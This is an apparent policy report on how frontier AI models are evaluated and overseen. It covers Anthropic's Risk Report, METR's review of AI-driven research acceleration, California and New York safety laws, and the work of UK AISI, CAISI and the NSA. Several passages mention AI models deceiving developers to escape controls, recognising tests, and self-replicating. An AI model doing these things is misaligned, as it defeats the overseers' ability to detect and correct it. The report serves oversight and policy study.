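Self-assessment has also brought out information that no regulator demanded. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, initially a sceptic of Anthropic's reports, credits the company with revealing a lot that was new and partly alarming in its 186-page report of August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, says the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers (the filters meant to block dangerous requests) that it had failed to notice for eleven months. The disclosure is to Anthropic's credit, but the company's full access to its own systems had not been enough to find the gap sooner.

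These advantages mostly help developers gather evidence and act on it. They matter less for the other two jobs, choosing the standard and judging whether a model meets it, where a conflict of interest does the most damage.

### Promises that depend on competitors

A developer that finds its model over a threshold may have to spend money on safeguards, delay a product or explain itself to governments. Anthropic's case is unusually well documented because the company filed an S-1, which American companies publish before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The people who decide whether AI is accelerating Anthropic's research dangerously therefore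 have a commercial interest in that acceleration.

Developers can be biased in evaluating their own models without being dishonest. Most evaluation results are ambiguous, and people under commercial pressure can choose the convenient interpretation without noticing. The pressure may not bias all results in the same direction, since a company might want investors to hear that its models are accelerating its research.

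The pressure on the rules themselves is easier to see. The executive summary of version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that the original version included a commitment to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a list of things it plans to do whatever its rivals do and a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

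Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as necessary until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions. Neither promise applies in a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when a pause would hurt the company most.

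Anthropic argues in its defence that risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Since April, the policy has also stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. The argument about competition has some force against a company stopping alone. But an alarming test result at Anthropic no longer has a fixed consequence, and the freedom to pause is a much weaker safeguard than a promise to do so.

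OpenAI had made a similar allowance ten months earlier. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the company reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and make sure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company, but considered the framework a weak commitment because it doesn't specify how confident OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work. Google acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them too.

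### METR's check of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company as a whole meets it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, if this is plausibly due in large part to automation, and if the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. In Anthropic's example, if models' effective scale normally grew 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth, or two years' progress in one.

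The company revised this definition on 8 July 2026, a week before the date of the models assessed in its next Risk Report. The new wording makes clear that a steady or slowing rate of progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to mark the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, which has proved hard to define. That describes the difficulty fairly, and Anthropic lists the change in its public changelog. But in few other industries could a company change a safety limit a week before measuring itself against it.

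The Risk Report came out on 14 August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but did not yet believe the speed had doubled. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), however, recounts that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but also found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. In Anthropic's example, that would mean 76-fold growth instead of 81-fold.

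METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same risk, and Anthropic had agreed to changes.

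METR had far more access than outside evaluators usually get. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

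METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main public measure, an Anthropic version of an index that combines many benchmarks, gives a speedup of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but only 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The public figures alone therefore don't show which side of its threshold Anthropic is on.

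METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The redactions covered intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a respectable reason, arguably based on safety as well as commercial interest, but it leaves outsiders to take METR's word instead of Anthropic's. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

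Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the redacted material, went further than her colleagues. On 6 November she argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. By then, Anthropic's S-1 had warned that the company "may imminently meet" it. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows either basis, so Anthropic could accept the result without accepting that its August report was wrong.

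The timing matters because crossing the threshold can trigger an outside review. Anthropic must arrange a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers models over the threshold and the company has redacted it so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether both conditions are met. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, though according to Mowshowitz it had not done so as of the August report. The discrepancy came to light because Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access. A less open company with the same policy could have judged its models to be just under the threshold and avoided the review that might have shown they were over it.

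Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to measures such as comprehensive logs of its AI development, ambitious security research and outside review of its reports. It does not require the company to stop anything unless one of the company's two promises that depend on competitors applies.

The August report's sections on deception got a lighter check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. It also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, the model family being assessed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but made no redactions.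 The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future. Reviewers who read only a developer's account of its tests can find a bad argument, but they can't detect that the model recognised a test and the developer misread the result.

### What California and New York require

Two state laws turn parts of this voluntary system into legal duties. Both draw on the companies' own policies, as GovAI notes. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to resemble California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

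Under SB 53, such a company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it uses outside evaluators. The company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe how far outsiders took part. It must also regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It may redact trade secrets and security information from what it publishes.

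SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. A company therefore can't comply by publishing only on biological weapons, even if its voluntary policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic addresses these legal definitions in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework describes how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code.

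Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. In California, these include cases where a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce it. According to the American Enterprise Institute, even the Hugging Face attack fell outside these definitions.

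Neither law gives officials or independent evaluators a right to test a model, and neither requires an audit. California's legislators removed an audit requirement before they passed SB 53. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and the law protects employees who report certain dangers. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The states could use these powers to punish a company that invented a result or ignored its own framework. They could do little about a weak test that was honestly reported, or about a public summary that turned "just below two, and possibly above" into "not yet". Outside audits come from a voluntary agreement, the White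 House Accord of September 2026.

Anthropic, itself a developer, says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough, with national rules harmonised to avoid a race to the bottom. For now, in the absence of such bodies, Anthropic describes its outside reviews as an experiment.

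## Government AI institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States

The British and American governments began testing frontier models before any law required developers to cooperate. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces UK AISI to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. Sunak announced the institute that November at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had already promised to give the institute their latest models before release.

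The American institute grew out of a 2023 executive order. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Neither institute has a legal right to access models, so both still depend on voluntary agreements like these.

### From agreement to report

CAISI's agreements let it evaluate a company's models before and after public release and do related research. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, it had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The CNN reporter Hadas Gold writes in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that CAISI deleted the announcement a few days later at the White House's request. Gold still refers to the centre's "existing agreements", so CAISI apparently removed only the notice.

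*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the methods of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) after about a year of work. The institute chose models that it expected to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computing power used in training as a rough guide, and acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems. It tested models before and after release. Ideally, it would test them again whenever a developer added a tool such as web search, or when outsiders found new ways to draw out a model's abilities.

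An evaluator may need two versions of a model. When CAISI compared American models with a Chinese one in July 2026, it measured their abilities on versions without system-level safeguards, such as the filters developers place around a model. It then measured how well the safeguards worked on the versions the public uses.

UK AISI planned three levels of testing, in which a worrying result at one level triggers the next:

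- Light tests are automated and take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. Other AI models grade many of the answers, and human experts' scores serve to calibrate the graders.
- Standard tests take one to two weeks. Staff work on drawing out the model's abilities by hand, develop new attacks on its safeguards and read some of the transcripts closely.
- Elevated tests can take several weeks. Experts probe the model at length, and the institute may run an uplift trial.

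This is a sensible way to ration experts' time, but it relies on the light tests not missing anything important. UK AISI lists this among its open questions. The schedule is also tight. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is enough to run the light tests but perhaps not to check them and write them up.

The institute then tells the developer what it found. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users get help with biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing GPT-5 in 2025. UK AISI doesn't certify models as safe, because it considers the science too immature.

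Some results are also made public. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises one set, which covered 95 narrow cyber tasks at four difficulty levels and simulated multi-step attacks. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of those simulations. UK AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which CAISI uses.

A government institute can draw on secrets that a private evaluator would struggle to get. UK AISI notes that working out how a model could contribute to a real attack often requires highly sensitive information about the attackers. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that only a government can properly measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

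### Money, staff and coverage

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because they include different sources of funding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Congress appropriated $10 million for this year and that CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, split across two years. Adding half of the loan gives about $15 million for the year, which is close to Gold's "less than $15 million". The $10 million appropriation is the better guide to what CAISI can count on, since the loan runs out.

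Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. UK AISI's funding would be a little under $90 million if the comparison uses the $15 million figure for CAISI. Gold counts roughly 30 people at CAISI, so UK AISI should have more than 90. That fits with a speech in October by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who mentioned "over a hundred exceptional technical experts", a figure that covers only technical staff.

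CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge in April. Chris Fall succeeded him, but a member of Congress later asked the commerce secretary why the centre had no permanent director.

CEPA says UK AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, while CAISI said in May that it had completed over 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Because an institute may evaluate the same model several times, CAISI's larger number doesn't show that it has tested more models.

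| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Set up by the government, without statutory powers | Set up by the executive, with duties that no statute defines |
| Yearly funding | Almost six times CAISI's | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan |
| Staff | Over 100 technical experts | About 30 |
| Developers with agreements | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | The same four and xAI |
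| Work reported | More than 30 models | More than 40 evaluations |
| Deception | Evidence from the July 2026 incident | None in its recent public assessments |
| Replication | RepliBench and later tests | None in its recent public assessments |
| Situational and evaluation awareness | Discussed in the July incident report | None in its recent public assessments |
| Cyber-offence | Single tasks and simulated networks | Single tasks |

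The CAISI column includes only the centre's published work, and the centre may test for much more in private. But its staff of thirty, some of whom also write standards and manage agreements, could hardly cover all four abilities in depth for every major release.

CEPA argues that UK AISI doesn't cover every threat, and that specialists such as METR and Apollo Research have filled the gaps in evaluating replication and deception. The argument is more convincing for deception than for replication, because UK AISI itself built one of the main test suites for replication.

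### Testing Chinese models without permission

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an institute can test one without its developer's consent, though usually only after release. Since the centre became CAISI in June 2025, all the model evaluations on NIST's list of its publications have been of models from Chinese companies. The first, in 2025, was of DeepSeek's models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned about censorship.

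CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, shows why outside testing can be useful. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the gap at about eight months. It had committed to nine benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them used non-public questions that DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on.

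CAISI combines the benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

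DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on one set of mathematics problems, 97% to 92%, but lost to it on cyber challenges, 32% to 46%. These results don't quite fit the assumption behind a single score, which is that tasks differ only in difficulty, so a better model is better at everything. CAISI weights its five domains equally, which is fair for describing general ability, but a security agency should look at the cyber result separately.

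CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) separates cyber abilities from overall capability. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but its cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a benchmark that asks models to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks, compared with 57% for Claude Mythos Preview.

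CAISI has an obvious national interest in how far Chinese models lag, but several results suggest that its evaluations are not biased. It found GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. British measurements are also consistent with CAISI's. In the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, both Chinese models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

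The GLM-5.2 assessment also tested safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing attacks with no stated criminal purpose. CAISI notes that users can remove trained-in refusals, but it left the model's in place even though it had the weights. This probably made little difference to the cyber scores, because the model rarely refused attack tasks with no stated criminal purpose. It would matter more in biology, where the model refused more often.

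CAISI reported nothing about deception, replication or awareness of testing, even though it had the model's weights on its own servers. Those abilities may matter more in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because nobody can recall an open-weight model's weights after release.

### Whether the new names narrowed the tests

When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, critics suspected that it would drop part of its work. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* argued that "safety" had also covered misinformation and AI's effects on society. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* described the change as a turn towards military and national-security uses, which AI Now considers risky in themselves.

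The government replied that nothing would change. In a statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records, a minister said the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had. The minister said the team concentrated on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on free speech or deciding what counts as bias.

The institute's early account of its methods listed four areas of testing. One was effects on society, including whether models could manipulate people's beliefs or give them harmful advice. An official list from October 2025 includes cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, but not wider effects on society.

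Work on the four abilities that cut across sectors fared better. In a letter about the renaming, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. UK AISI published RepliBench two months after the renaming and continued to test models for replication.

The American case is less clear. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI kept testing models after it was renamed, though people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. CAISI's recent public assessments concentrate on cyber-offence, other technical skills and safeguards. This may reflect the administration's priorities, though a small staff would also favour tests that software can score. CAISI keeps most of its evaluations private, so outsiders can't tell whether it stopped testing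 for deception or replication, or doesn't publish the results.

### What a finding can change

UK AISI's findings on Claude Mythos Preview reached business leaders through a government letter, although they had no legal force. CEPA reports that UK AISI was the only non-American body with access to judge the model's safety, and that it published its evaluation within a week. In *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), a letter dated 15 April 2026, two British ministers told business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that once took rare expertise. The law firm Wiggin notes that the letter cited UK AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. The finding helped possible victims to prepare, but the decision about who could use Mythos was made outside Britain.

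The institutes' findings can also improve a model directly. Developers describe a model's tests and risks in a document called a system card. According to Transformer, the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British institute is better at the work. This is weak evidence, since CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies or the government preferred not to publish. The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June, Transformer reports, although the one on GLM-5.2 appeared in July.

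UK AISI also has closer links to people in power than CAISI does. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has served as the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. On 29 November 2026 the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remained "highly uncertain". Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. CAISI had only a peripheral role in the American decisions to restrict Mythos and Fable and to delay GPT-5.6.

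This influence depends on whether ministers and companies want to listen. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

Developers have already withheld models from UK AISI. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models before release, according to Mark Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The committee's chair called on the next government to name any developer that refused access, WiredGov reported. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Anthropic was one of the four companies that promised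 access in 2023, and it had given the institute early access to Mythos months before the report.

A serious argument for leaving the institutes without enforcement powers is that a developer may be more willing to share unfinished models and admit problems to an evaluator that can't fine it or ban its product. If the evaluator were also the regulator, the developer's lawyers might limit what it shared to what the law required. UK AISI calls itself a "constructive partner" to developers, and CEPA thinks its recruits from Google DeepMind and other leading companies helped it win developers' trust. OpenAI's fixes for vulnerabilities in GPT-5 are a good example of what such trust can achieve.

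But the example is an easy case for voluntary cooperation, because a developer gains from learning about a flaw it can fix before release. It gains much less from a finding that its model deceives its overseers, if nobody knows how to fix that and the only option is to delay the release. Voluntary cooperation will probably work worst for findings like that.

### The British debate on statutory powers

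Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After it won the election, its ministers began drafting a bill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the bill would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn UK AISI into an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers.

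By the summer of 2025 the government was less keen to give UK AISI statutory powers. When an MP asked about such powers that July, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave a similar answer in the House of Lords in October, as Parallel Parliament records. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces an exchange from May 2026 in which Narayan listed the government's three main measures as UK AISI, a market for AI assurance, and regulation at the point of use. An MP then suggested that voluntary commitments were no longer enough.

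In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Oli Ritchie argues that the case for a law has grown stronger since the manifesto. In 2024 the case rested largely on abilities models might one day have, but Mythos has since found thousands of previously unknown security flaws.

On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee found that no single body coordinates the many regulators involved, and that developers can too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. It wants to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and make whoever can best prevent a harm responsible for it.

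The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. A regulator designed around those harms would need very different staff from one that tests whether a model can copy itself. If the bill followed the committee's priorities, UK AISI would probably still have to do the technical testing, and the bill would need a separate clause to give the institute access.

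The government has neither accepted nor ruled out a bill. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said the government would not rely on law alone.

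The business committee's November report deals more directly with frontier models. It lists the lack of power to demand access to a model and the lack of power to stop its release as separate gaps. Parliament could therefore give UK AISI a right to test models and leave decisions about restricting them to ministers or a regulator. This would keep the institute out of enforcement, but developers would know that its findings could lead to a ban, so they might still be less open with it than they are now.

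A right of access would also be hard to enforce abroad. The committee acknowledges that companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the strongest models. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model in the country, but a developer might then release its models there later or not at all. Developers would be more likely to comply if other large markets made the same demand.

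If the institute gained more power, it would itself need closer scrutiny. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to UK AISI's director on 7 September that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. The institute's representatives gave evidence on 13 October, the same day as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

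On 30 November Burnham set out four principles for AI: human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good (Byrne, 2026). For verification, independent experts would check whether developers are managing the risks, perhaps while working inside the companies. In the exchange, published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne asked whether the companies would accept this, given how much evidence Anthropic had redacted from METR's assessment. Burnham answered that the principles came partly from conversations with the leading developers, some of whom now thought governments needed to intervene. He presented the principles as the start of a discussion that Britain would lead during its G20 presidency in 2027.

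## National-security agencies and the American dispute over who leads

American officials disagreed over which institution should test AI models. Anthropic set off the argument in April 2026 by announcing Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes three factions in the Trump administration. The Commerce Department wanted to keep building on CAISI's agreements with developers. National-security officials wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate frontier models before release, and pro-industry aides argued that any regulation could slow American companies.

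The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office headed by Sean Cairncross, proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies. Commerce officials replied that this would drive companies away from voluntary cooperation, and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon.

Commerce lost influence in May. Gold reports that the White House had CAISI delete its announcement of three new agreements, because it would conflict with a planned executive order, and told the centre to stay out of meetings between agencies. Trump then called off the signing of that order on 21 May. According to The Next Web, the draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) adds that the draft included a 90-day preview of new models for the government, and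 that Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June shortens the preview to 30 days and does not mention CAISI.

### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave three departments 60 days to set up a testing programme: the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency). They had to consult several other officials, including the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body.

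The departments had to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. It is unclear from the wording whether the director sets the threshold, decides which models exceed it, or both. Most commentators assume that the director at least decides on individual models.

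They also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

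The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. Thirty days is a fairly generous limit on testing time, slightly longer than the 20 business days in the EU's code. But the wording is "up to" 30 days, so testing could be much shorter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the 90-day version, said that companies could comply with the 30-day version without delaying any releases.

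Section 3 rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence or permit for AI models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the president could not lawfully have created one anyway without statutory authority.

Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense, argues that the programme is less voluntary than it looks: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right about models already on the market, which the NSA can test without asking the developer. But the agency presumably needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model, so a company that doesn't join the programme could avoid the label until launch.

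The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear who has the resources to develop the benchmark. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead, and says that the administration has cut the staff of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency by a third. Most of the technical work will probably fall to the NSA, whatever roles the order gives the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency.

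### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete. The benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the official told reporters that this was no reason to share it with everyone, according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reports that several large technology companies went to Washington the day after the announcement to review the framework, and Fortune (2026) says that those present agreed to the arrangement.

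The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it. The table compares the order with what officials and reporters had made public by then.

| Question | Executive Order 14409 | Made public since |
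|---|---|---|
| How capable must a model be? | Above a threshold based on a classified benchmark | Nothing |
| Which kinds of model count? | No exclusions | Open-weight models are outside the programme |
| Who are the trusted partners? | Developers and the government choose them together | No list and no criteria |
| Which developers take part? | Any that volunteer | Those at the August meeting agreed, but nobody has confirmed that a model has gone through |
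| May developers also share models with foreign governments? | Not addressed | Nothing |

The last question matters a good deal to UK AISI, which depends on early access to American models.

The exclusion of open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds, because testing before release matters most when nobody can recall the model afterwards. Open-weight models have lagged behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, so the risk may be smaller for now, but the White House has not publicly made that argument. On the day the White House told developers about the exclusion, Cairncross said at a security conference that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

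The NSA's ambitions are broader than the programme. On 27 August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that Kosiba named no companies, and that "access" could mean using a finished product or testing an unreleased one.

### The halt to CAISI's publications

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account. CAISI was to continue testing internally. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought the order was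 giving a new group the work that CAISI already did.

Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on flaws in DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise". He asked for the two to work together and for CAISI to publish what it could, but not for CAISI to replace the NSA.

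The halt was not complete. NIST released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's report, and still lists it among the centre's news. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, also published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a Chinese model that came out on 16 July.

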